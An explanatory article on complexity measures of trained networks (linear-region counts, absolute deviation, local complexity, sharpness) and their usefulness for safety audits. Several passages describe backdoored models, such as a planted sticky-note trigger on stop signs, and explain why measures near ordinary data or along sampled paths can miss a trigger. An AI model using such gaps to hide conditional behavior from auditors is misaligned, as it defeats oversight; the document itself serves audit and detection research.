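# Measuring the complexity of a trained network's function for safety audits

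## What it means to measure the complexity of a trained network

A complexity measure for a neural network is a number that describes how intricate the network's behavior is. Researchers developed most of these measures to explain why very large networks do well on data they weren't trained on. Some now hope to use them in safety audits, where an auditor has to judge a finished model and wants warning of behavior that ordinary testing would miss. Whether the measures can serve this purpose depends on exactly what they measure.

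A neural network uses a series of layers to turn an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of *weights*, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The *architecture* specifies the number of layers, their widths, and the nonlinear function. A designer chooses the architecture before training sets the weights. The training algorithm computes a *loss*, which grows as the network's outputs on the training examples move away from the correct answers, and changes the weights in many small steps to reduce it.

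*Training error* is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. *Test error* is the share it gets wrong of the examples held back from training. The difference between them is the *generalization gap*, and a network with a small gap generalizes well in the sense most of this literature uses.

### The function, the weights and the architecture

Two ReLU networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, consider a network with two weights, u and v, that computes v · ReLU(u · x). With u = 1 and v = 1, it returns every positive input unchanged, and with u = 10 and v = 0.1, it computes exactly the same function. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next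 layer's weights by the same number leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged.

The function is also distinct from the architecture. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, illustrate this with the formula ax² + bx + c, which can express any quadratic but becomes the straight line x + 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. They call the upper limit of what an architecture can express its *expressive capacity*, and the complexity of the function at one setting of the weights its *effective complexity*. Effective complexity can be far lower than expressive capacity. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) points out that a ReLU network of any size counts as a linear model if all its units stay in their linear range for every valid input.

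The number of weights is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of complexity because networks with the same number of weights can learn very different functions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 weights, roughly 33 for each of the 50,000 training images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again, without retuning the training settings. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data. On test images, the network trained on true labels scored 85.75%, while the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.2%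 of the random labels.

Any quantity that depends only on the architecture takes the same value for both CIFAR-10 networks, so it cannot explain a difference of 76 percentage points between them. The result also undercut the standard theory. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, under this theory, training error is probably close to test error if the whole class of functions available to a learner has low capacity, meaning little flexibility to fit arbitrary labels. The theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit random labels. Capacity is also different from parameter count, since the family of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity but only one parameter, α.

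Measuring the trained function does separate the two situations. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) searched a small box around each data point for an input that the network would put in a different class. The share of points with such a neighbor, called the critical sample ratio, indicates how densely the network's decision boundaries run through the data. It was much higher for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real images. An auditor will rarely face a contrast as stark as the one between real data and data with nothing in it to learn, but the result shows that effective complexity can be measured and can differ between networks with the same architecture.

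### Changing the input and changing the weights

The critical sample ratio is an *input-space measure*, which means the researcher keeps the weights fixed and observes how the output changes with the input. Other input-space measures include the number of linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a ReLU network is a single linear function, and the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network magnifies a small change of input. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* relates the Lipschitz constant to training, with more complex networks taking a longer path through weight space. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce the *effective degree* in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. They gradually blend one data point into another, record the network's output along the way, and fit a polynomial to it. The polynomial needs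 higher powers when the output swings back and forth than when it changes steadily. The effective degree is the sum of the powers, each weighted by the size of its coefficient, averaged over many pairs of points.

For a *weight-space measure*, the researcher instead keeps the data fixed and tracks how the loss changes as the weights move. If the two-weight network has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, its squared-error loss is (uv − 1)². We can draw this loss for positive weights as a landscape, with u running east, v running north and the loss as height. The lowest ground is a valley along the curve uv = 1, where the loss is zero.

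The *gradient* at any point on this map is the list of slopes, one per weight. It points uphill, so training steps the other way, and it is zero on the valley floor. The gradient doesn't describe the shape of the valley, but the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, does this by recording how the slopes change. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At u = 1, v = 1, the eigenvalues are 4 across the valley and 0 along it. Raising both weights by 0.1 moves across the valley and increases the loss to 0.0441, while raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 moves along it and increases the loss to only 0.0001. A direction like the second, in which the loss barely changes, is called a *flat direction*.

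Moving along the valley to u = 10, v = 0.1 raises the larger eigenvalue to about 200, fifty times its earlier value, without changing the function. The main hazard of weight-space measures is that they can change when the function does not. This affects sharpness, the rate at which the loss rises when the weights shift. Cheng and colleagues reduce the problem by scaling the Hessian by the size of each weight, which gives a corrected eigenvalue of 4 at both settings in the toy example. They caution that rescaling is only one way different weights can give the same function, so the correction is partial.

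The Hessian of a real network is too large to write out. For a network with 1.6 million weights, it would have about 2.7 trillion entries, so researchers estimate its largest eigenvalue, or the sum of all its eigenvalues, from repeated probes. Both families of measure also need data, one for inputs to start from and the other for examples on which to compute the loss. A different choice of data can give a different number for the same network.

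### Three things a measure might predict

Generalization, as defined above, is an average over inputs like those in the test set. For language models, a good average can hide failure on a particular kind of question. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave partly trained models a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks held steady throughout.

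*Memorization* is defined for single training examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines it as the probability that a network gets an example right when the example was in its training set, minus the probability that it does so when the example was left out. If these probabilities are 95% and 20%, the memorization value is 0.75. Computing this directly requires retraining many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples means millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand networks on random subsets and compared those that included an example with those that did not. An auditor with only one finished model can use neither method, so a proxy computed from the model itself would be useful.

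*Hidden conditional behavior* appears only under a condition that ordinary testing does not meet. If somebody planted it, it is called a *backdoor*, and the input feature that sets it off is called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training set. One of their networks classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a yellow sticky note, but its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. A network can also acquire such a weakness without an attacker, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass.

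A measure that succeeds at one of these tasks may be useless for another. For example, a measure that tracked the generalization gap perfectly would give the same value to any two networks with the same gap. A backdoored street-sign reader can have nearly the same gap as a clean one, so the more closely a measure tracks the gap, the less it can help detect the backdoor.

A network can also memorize heavily and still perform well on new data, because a rare example may be the only one the network can learn similar cases from. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorization values of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. A backdoor need not involve memorization in this sense. If hundreds of doctored images share a trigger, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing,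 since the network still learns the trigger from the rest.

### Scoring a prediction

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no result that links the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a class of models, to good generalization. The case for any measure is therefore empirical, and it depends on how researchers judge whether a measure works.

The usual score for how well a complexity measure predicts generalization is a rank correlation. A pair of trained networks agrees if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger generalization gap, and disagrees otherwise. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs in a collection that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for an exactly reversed one. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) computed τ for 40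 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers.

They also showed that a worthless measure can score well. A measure that detects only how many layers a network has, and guesses at random between networks of equal depth, would reach a τ of 0.362 in their collection because depth and the gap happened to be correlated. When they compared only networks that differed in a single training choice, and averaged over the seven choices they had varied, the score fell to 0.11.

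A measure that predicts well on average can still fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Newer measures can look much better on a given set of networks. Effective degree, for example, had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the gap across 27 training configurations of one CIFAR-10 classifier. This is strong evidence that the measure works on those networks, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a network of unknown origin.

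To answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has a backdoor, a detector gives each model a number, and someone picks a threshold above which to raise the alarm. A clean model above the threshold is a *false positive*, and a backdoored model below it is a *false negative*. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one, which is 0.5 if the detector is guessing. If three clean models score 1, 2 and 4 and two backdoored ones score 3 and 5, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

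A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose it screens 1,000 clean models and 10 backdoored ones, and flags 5% of the clean models and 9 of the backdoored ones. Then 50 of the 59 flagged models are clean.

### The auditor's question

An auditor often has just one finished model to judge, and perhaps none of its training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, note that many organizations get their models from outside vendors or public repositories, with little or no view of how they were trained. A rank correlation describes a population of models, but the auditor has only one, and to call its complexity value high, the auditor needs to know what is normal for comparable models. What is normal can shift for trivial reasons.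 Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, switched the training algorithm for one image classifier and saw the path norm, a well-regarded measure based on the model's weights, drop from around 100,000 to around 0.1 on small training sets, while test error barely changed. Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models and where the analysts had a reference set for comparison, and that it became much less effective on large, complex models.

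## Counting the linear regions of image classifiers

The graph of a ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces, one per linear region, joined at their edges. Counting these regions is the most direct way to measure the function's effective complexity. A network needs bends to fit an intricate pattern, and more regions allow more bends. An auditor can do the count with only the weights and some inputs, without labels or training records. However, experiments on image classifiers suggest that the count mostly reflects network size, and that what remains after accounting for size is hard to interpret.

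### How ReLU units divide the input space

A ReLU unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the *bias*, is positive, and off when it is negative. In a network with two inputs, the points at which a first-layer unit switches form a straight line across the plane. Three of these units produce three lines, which cut the plane into at most seven regions. No unit switches inside a region, so the network's output there is a linear function of the input. With images, the inputs are pixel values, and each line becomes a flat surface in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

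A second-layer unit also switches along a line, but this line has kinks. Within one first-layer region, the unit receives a linear function of the input, so its switching points lie on a straight line. In the neighboring region, a different set of first-layer units is on, so the line continues at a different angle. The second layer subdivides the regions of the first, and the third layer subdivides them again.

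Stacking layers can multiply the regions very quickly. Take a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Two ReLU units are enough to produce it:

2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output of these two units then feeds into a second copy of them. As x moves from 0 to 0.5, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As x moves from 0.5 to 1, the first copy's output falls back to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. Two copies therefore produce two tents, three produce four, and each further copy doubles the number.

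*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) presents Matus Telgarsky's version of this sawtooth, which has 2^n teeth and needs only 3n + 4 units. With n = 10, 34 units produce 1,024 teeth. Each tooth has a rising and a falling side, so the function has about 2,048 linear regions.

The structure is also very fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, the number of pieces dropped sharply. The doubling relies on each tent covering the full range from 0 to 1. If noise lowers the first peak, the next copy receives a narrower range of inputs, and each later copy can stretch the error by another factor of two. So the sawtooth shows expressive capacity rather than effective complexity, as the same 34 neurons have only one region if all their weights are zero.

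The maximum number of regions can mislead even as a description of architectures. Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, compared an ordinary network with a permutation-invariant one, whose output stays the same when its inputs are reordered. The invariant network can represent far fewer functions. Yet if both have n inputs and a single layer of mn hidden units, the maximum number of regions grows at least in proportion to m^n for both. Many of the invariant network's regions are copies of one another, because swapping two inputs maps one region onto another with a matching function. Takai and colleagues therefore propose to count linear functions as one if a rotation, reflection or shift can turn one into another.

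### Regions along a line

Hanin and Rolnick studied where typical networks fall between one region and the exponential maximum. Their main theorem covers networks with random weights, before training. For a ReLU network with a single input, the average number of regions in an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length times the number of neurons. The same holds along any fixed line through a high-dimensional input space. How the neurons are divided into layers has little effect on this average, provided the layers are not very narrow.

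At standard random initialization, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints over a limited stretch of input. The contributions of different layers therefore add up, contrary to the intuition that every layer multiplies the regions of the one before. A neuron creates a breakpoint wherever its total crosses zero. In the sawtooth, the totals in the later layers swing up and down hundreds of times and can cross zero on every swing. Standard random initialization keeps the slope of each neuron's total moderate, so over a limited stretch of input the total can't keep swinging across a wide range, and it passes through any particular value only a few times.

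The theorem does not strictly apply after training, because training makes the weights depend on the data, but Hanin and Rolnick argue that its assumptions remain reasonable. To check, they trained several networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, until the networks reached test accuracies of 95% to 98%. In each of six runs, they drew 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image, and computed the exact number of regions along each line. Before training, there was about one region per neuron. The count fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its initial value over 20 passes through the data.

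Two other measurements gave consistent results. In a plane through images of a 0, a 1 and a 2, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units had on the order of 192² (about 37,000) regions, as expected from the number of neurons alone. Throughout training, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons.

If the number of regions along a line stays close to the number of neurons whatever the network has learned, an auditor can learn little about a particular model from the count beyond what is mostly clear from its architecture. Any useful information would have to come from the smaller variations around that number. Hanin and Rolnick found that regions first grew and then shrank during training. They speculate that this is connected to the finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn general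 patterns before they memorize individual examples.

### When the count moves a long way

MNIST is an easy task, and harder tasks can change the number of linear regions much more. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, small enough to list every region inside a square. They trained the networks on 200 to 10,000 random points in the square, each with a random label.

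The networks had about 1,151 regions before training. After 10,000 passes through the data, those with 200 points to memorize had 1,950 regions on average, and those with 500 had 3,929. With more points the count fell, to 2,774 for 1,000 points, 452 for 5,000, and 68 for 10,000. Plots of the networks with 10,000 points show that they never formed an effective decision boundary. A low count can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple rule or that it has failed to learn much. The count also depends on the training algorithm. When Qi and colleagues replaced Adam, a popular algorithm that adapts its step sizes, with plain gradient descent on small batches, the count for 5,000 points rose from 452 to 962.

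The same experiments show that training uses little of an architecture's capacity. Qi and colleagues proved that a network with three hidden layers needs at least two neurons to represent a function with four linear pieces, but the smallest network that reliably learned such a function in their tests had 108 neurons.

The training objective can also change the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features) in seven ways and counted the regions in a plane through three images. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy. An encoder trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, had 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy.

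Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that measurements of regions can reliably indicate model performance. Their own results make this hard to accept when the training method varies. On MNIST, MoCo, a second label-free method, produced 8,731 regions against SimCLR's 4,297, but its accuracy was 66.4% against 83.5%. Across all seven MNIST encoders, the rankings by regions and by accuracy have a Kendall's τ of about 0.52. Encoders with more regions therefore tended to be more accurate, mainly because the supervised methods had many regions and the highest accuracy. A measure of harmful complexity should instead correlate negatively with accuracy.

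### Measuring how far the function bends

One reason for these results may be that a count gives every region equal weight. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, a function shaped like a single tent of height 1 has two linear pieces, while a row of 50 teeth, each of height 0.01, has 100. The second function is 50 times as complex by region count, even though its graph would look almost flat.

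Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, designed a measure that would rank these two functions the other way round. They take two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and follow the network's output along the straight line between them. They also draw the straight line that joins the output at x₀ to the output at x₁. The *absolute deviation* is the area between the two:

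∫ |f(x₀ + td) − [f(x₀) + t(f(x₁) − f(x₀))]| · ‖d‖ dt, for t from 0 to 1, with d = x₁ − x₀

This measure is 0.5 for the single tent and 0.005 for the row of tiny teeth. It is zero if the output changes at a steady rate, and it grows with the size of the bends and the length over which they last. A classifier has one output per class, so Gamba and colleagues compute a deviation for each output and combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

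They also needed to count regions in larger networks than earlier studies had. Sampling points at regular intervals can miss small regions, so their algorithm calculates how far each unit is from switching in the chosen direction, moves just past the nearest switch, and repeats. It finds every region longer than about 10⁻⁶.

A line through arbitrary pixel values would pass mostly through unrecognizable images, so Gamba and colleagues built their paths from 1,024 training images. They shifted each image to eight positions around a small circle and joined the shifted images with straight lines, which gave a closed path on which the image stayed recognizable. They computed region density and absolute deviation along the same 1,024 paths for every network.

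Gamba and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10. One was VGG8, a plain convolutional network with eight layers, and the other was a narrow version of ResNet18, a deeper network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. They also trained VGG8 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In some runs they replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and continued training until the network fitted every label. This is a graded version of Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment. A network that memorizes more wrong labels must compute a more convoluted function, so a good complexity measure should rise with the share of random labels.

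Absolute deviation mostly rose with label noise. It was lowest for clean labels and highest at the two greatest noise levels, but it did not separate 40% from 60% noise in VGG8 or 60% from 80% in ResNet18. Region density rose with noise in ResNet18 but fell in VGG8. For each pair of networks in the left-hand column, the table shows the share of paths on which each measure was higher for the first network than for the second, averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10.

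| Comparison | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, density | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels vs clean | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 40% noisy labels vs clean | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 100% noisy labels vs clean | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No data augmentation vs augmentation | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Trained vs untrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

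Data augmentation means training on shifted or otherwise altered copies of the images, which encourages a smoother function. Training without it raised the deviation on almost every path. It also lowered the density on almost every path in ResNet18, but in VGG8 the effect on density varied greatly from run to run.

The VGG8 density results reverse the ResNet18 pattern, with fewer than one path in a hundred having more regions after training on noisy labels than after training on clean ones. This is more troublesome than random error in the measure, because an auditor who learned from ResNet18 that high density signals memorized noise would flag the cleanest VGG8 networks as suspicious.

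Gamba and colleagues also tested whether density and deviation rank the paths in a given network similarly by complexity. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ. It ranged from −0.15, for VGG8 trained on clean labels without augmentation, to 0.27, for ResNet18 trained on entirely random labels. Across all their networks, deviation also predicted test error better than density did, and networks with the same density differed widely in test error. Gamba and colleagues offer deviation as a way to judge density, rather than as a new predictor of generalization.

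### Double descent

The two measures differed most when Gamba and colleagues varied the size of the network. According to classical statistics, test error should fall as a model gets larger and captures more of the real pattern, then rise as it begins to fit noise. In neural networks, test error often falls again past the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the network can just fit every training example. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*.

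Gamba and colleagues reproduced double descent with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. They varied the base width, which sets the number of channels in each layer, up to the standard 64, and trained every network for 400 passes through the data without augmentation or other safeguards against overfitting. Up to a width of 4, test error fell as width increased, and the networks still got more than 30% of the training examples wrong. Test error then rose to a peak at a width of 16, where training error first reached zero. Beyond 16, test error fell again, although the wider networks still fit every wrong label.

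Region density increased with width throughout. By that measure the widest network was the most complex, yet it generalized better than the network at the threshold. Absolute deviation was low for the narrowest networks, peaked at a width of 16, and then fell along with test error.

The two results are consistent if neighboring regions become more alike as the network grows. A network at the threshold is barely flexible enough to fit the wrong labels and has to bend sharply to reach them. A wider network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. It has more units, so it crosses more boundaries, but the linear function changes less at each. Low deviation is not always a good sign, because the narrowest networks also had low deviation when they had not learned the training set.

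### Counting only near the data

Some researchers have responded by changing where and how they count regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) defines *local complexity* as the density of region boundaries around typical data points, averaged over small random changes to the biases.

The averaging deals with the problem that the sawtooth exposed. Regions that exist only at one exact setting of the weights contribute little, because most of the random changes destroy them. It also gives a convenient formula. Write z(x) for a unit's total before it adds its bias. The local complexity is then approximately the sum, over all units, of the average of

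‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x))

where ‖∇z(x)‖ is how steeply the total changes with the input, and ρ is the bell curve that describes the randomly shifted switching point. The average runs over data points and over the random changes, and it leaves out a unit wherever the unit has no effect on the output. A unit therefore adds most to the local complexity if it is close to switching at many data points and if small changes of input move its total a long way. Because the random changes have a fixed size, the result depends partly on the scale of the weights, and two networks that compute the same function can receive different values.

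Patel and Montúfar connect this number to the *total variation*, which they define as the average steepness of the network's output at the data points. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, their theorem states that

local complexity ≥ (L · c / C) · total variation

Here L is the number of layers, c depends on the size of the random changes, and C is the largest factor by which the rest of the network, starting from any layer, can magnify a change. If local complexity is low and C is moderate, the output must be nearly flat around typical inputs. That makes *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, harder to find by following the gradient. The reverse doesn't hold, since a flat function can still have many boundaries around the data. The theorem also becomes weaker if C grows during training, and Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that it may not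 fully explain how the two quantities move together. They leave deriving a bound on the generalization gap to future work.

The theorem was partly meant to explain an experimental result that Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They use "local complexity" to mean a simpler count. They place a tiny frame of corner points, usually 50, around a data point, pass the corners through the network, and count the units whose total is positive at some corners and negative at others. Each such unit has a boundary running through the neighborhood.

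Humayun and colleagues tracked this count through very long training runs and found three phases. The count usually fell at first, then rose, generally until the network fitted its training data. Much later it fell again, around test images as well as training images. They drew the exact regions in planes through three MNIST images after this second fall, and found that the boundaries between regions had gathered along the decision boundary, leaving large areas around the data with almost no boundaries.

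The late fall came just before the network became more resistant to adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues found that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist them only after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 steps its accuracy on them almost equaled its accuracy on ordinary test images. This delay is related to *grokking*, in which a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. With randomly labeled MNIST images, training on more images made the rise longer and the fall later, as one would expect if boundaries stay near the data for as long as the network is memorizing.

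This is the best evidence for region counts, because the count changes together with something that matters. But the evidence concerns changes during training, and an auditor usually sees only the final network. Since the count falls, rises and falls again, a single middling value could come from any of the three phases. *Batch normalization*, a common design choice, also disrupts the pattern. It rescales the totals in each layer according to their average and spread over the current batch of examples, which pulls region boundaries toward the data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a CIFAR-10 network, the delayed robustness disappeared. In a ResNet18 trained with it on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. A high value could thus reflect memorization, training that stopped early or batch normalization.

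Counting regions near the data could also miss a backdoor, because an auditor's trusted set contains ordinary inputs and a trigger moves the input away from them. The region around a clean photograph of a stop sign could be large and flat whether or not adding a sticky note would change the network's answer. Neither Patel and Montúfar nor Humayun and colleagues tested their measures on backdoored networks.

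### The difficulty of an exact count

An auditor might prefer to count every region in the whole input space to avoid choosing paths or neighborhoods. One obstacle is that researchers disagree about what to count. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identified six definitions in the literature that give different counts. Some are based on which units are on or off, and others on the pieces of the function itself. One small network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition.

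The larger obstacle is computing time. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of a network with just one hidden layer is *#P-hard* under all six definitions. This means that a fast method would also give fast methods for a huge family of other counting problems, and computer scientists believe no such methods exist. It is easy to tell whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. With two hidden layers, even this is *NP-hard* under the four definitions that depend only on the function, which means that a fast method would also solve many well-known search problems. With three or more hidden layers, under the same four definitions, it is NP-hard even to estimate the count to within a factor of 2^n, where n is the number of inputs (for MNIST images, 2^n has 237 digits).

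The proof for two hidden layers turns a logical formula into a network. Each input stands for one of the formula's variables, with 0 for false and 1 for true. If no combination of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere. Otherwise, the output is zero except for a small bump around the matching point. Checking whether the network has more than one region therefore also determines whether the formula has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for all formulas. The bump is much like a backdoor, since the network gives the same answer almost everywhere and a different one at a spot that may take an exponentially long search to find.

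These are worst-case results, and regions may be easier to count in a network trained on photographs than in one built from a logic puzzle. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks may allow faster counting because they tend to have fewer regions. For now, exact counts are limited to lines, planes and spaces with very few dimensions. Qi and colleagues stopped at three inputs. Before training, a network with 96 hidden units had 12,657 regions inside a cube for three inputs, compared with about 1,151 inside a square for two. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a path or plane samples very little of the space and may easily miss the regions that respond to a trigger.

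### Smooth activation functions

Most language models have no linear regions to count. They replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as the GeLU, which is close to zero when a unit's total is very negative, close to the total when the total is large and positive, and gently curved in between. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as the total passes zero, whereas the slope of a GeLU changes only from about 0.49 to 0.51 as the total goes from −0.01 to 0.01. No stretch of the GeLU curve is exactly straight, so in general a network of these units isn't exactly linear on any region. Language models also have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text by multiplying quantities that all depend on the input. Because of these products, the models wouldn't be piecewise linear even if every unit used a ReLU.

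The method of Humayun and colleagues still produces a number in this setting, because checking whether a unit's total changes sign doesn't require a ReLU. They applied it to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as it learned modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). The count near the data fell as the network grokked. They also trained a 12-layer GPT-style model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. Its local complexity began its late fall before test accuracy peaked, and kept falling while the model became more resistant to small adversarial changes in its internal representation of the text.

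The pattern resembles the one in image classifiers, but the number has a looser meaning. A change of sign marks the border between two linear functions for a ReLU, but for a GeLU it shows only that the unit is operating in the curved part of its range. Using zero as the dividing line for a GeLU is a convention carried over from the ReLU.

Absolute deviation is easier to apply to language models than region counting, since comparing an output with a straight line doesn't require identifying linear regions. An auditor would have to approximate the area between the output and the line from sampled points, because the exact calculation that Gamba and colleagues use adds up one linear piece at a time. Text creates a problem for both approaches. The point halfway between two photographs is a blended photograph, which a classifier could in principle receive. But a language model represents each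 token as a list of numbers, and the point halfway between two such lists usually corresponds to no token. The model's output may bend sharply there without affecting its response to real text.

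## Sharpness of the loss as a predictor of generalization

Counting linear regions strictly applies only to networks built from ReLUs or similar units, but an auditor can measure sharpness in any network that has weights and a loss, including a language model. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the trained weights change slightly. If it barely rises, the network should also do well on new data. Sharpness predicts generalization in some collections of image classifiers, but in others it is uninformative or the sharper networks generalize better. The result depends heavily on how researchers define sharpness.

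### Three definitions

*Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise in the loss L within a chosen distance ρ of the trained weights w:

max L(w + Δ) − L(w), over all changes Δ of length at most ρ

*Average-case sharpness* is the average rise in the loss when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight. *Largest-eigenvalue sharpness* is the largest eigenvalue λ of the loss's Hessian, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

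For small weight changes at a minimum, the first two measures depend only on the Hessian. Worst-case sharpness is about ½λρ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue, and average-case sharpness is about ½σ² times the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. The two-weight network from earlier, with loss (uv − 1)², has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at u = v = 1. With ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, both formulas give 0.02, while the exact values are 0.0214 and 0.0201. The formulas fail where the loss near the minimum is flatter than a parabola, which is one motivation for the local learning coefficient.

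Worst-case and average-case sharpness can differ greatly in a large network. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the Hessian of its loss has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero. A step in the steep direction then raises the loss a million times as much as the average random step of the same length, because a random step moves mostly along flat directions.

Finding the worst direction exactly takes too much computation for a real network, so a common shortcut is to take a single step uphill along the gradient. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), for instance, takes one such step for each small batch of data and averages the results. This raises the loss, but not necessarily by as much as the worst direction would.

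### Why a flat minimum might generalize

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that flat minima correspond to simpler models because they have shorter descriptions. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves by 0.1, we need to specify the weight only to within 0.1, which takes about 3.3 bits for a weight between −1 and 1. At a sharper minimum, where we need to specify the same weight to within 0.001, it takes about 10 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a network with a short description is less likely to fit its training data by luck.

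PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") turns this intuition into a guarantee. It applies to a noisy network, whose weights come from a distribution Q around the trained weights. The theory compares Q with a distribution P that someone fixed before seeing the data. Cheng and colleagues give a standard version for a loss between 0 and 1 and m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

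test loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m]

KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far Q is from P. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation σ, and P is centered at zero, it equals ‖w‖²/2σ², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. More noise (a larger σ) reduces this term but raises the training loss by about ½σ² times the Hessian trace, so only a flat network can have a lot of noise added without a large increase in loss.

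For example, with 50,000 training examples, ‖w‖² = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.71 when σ = 0.1 and about 0.14 when σ = 0.5. If the trace is 0.1, the larger noise adds only 0.0125 to the training loss, so it gives a much better bound. If the trace is 10, it adds 1.25, which makes the bound useless.

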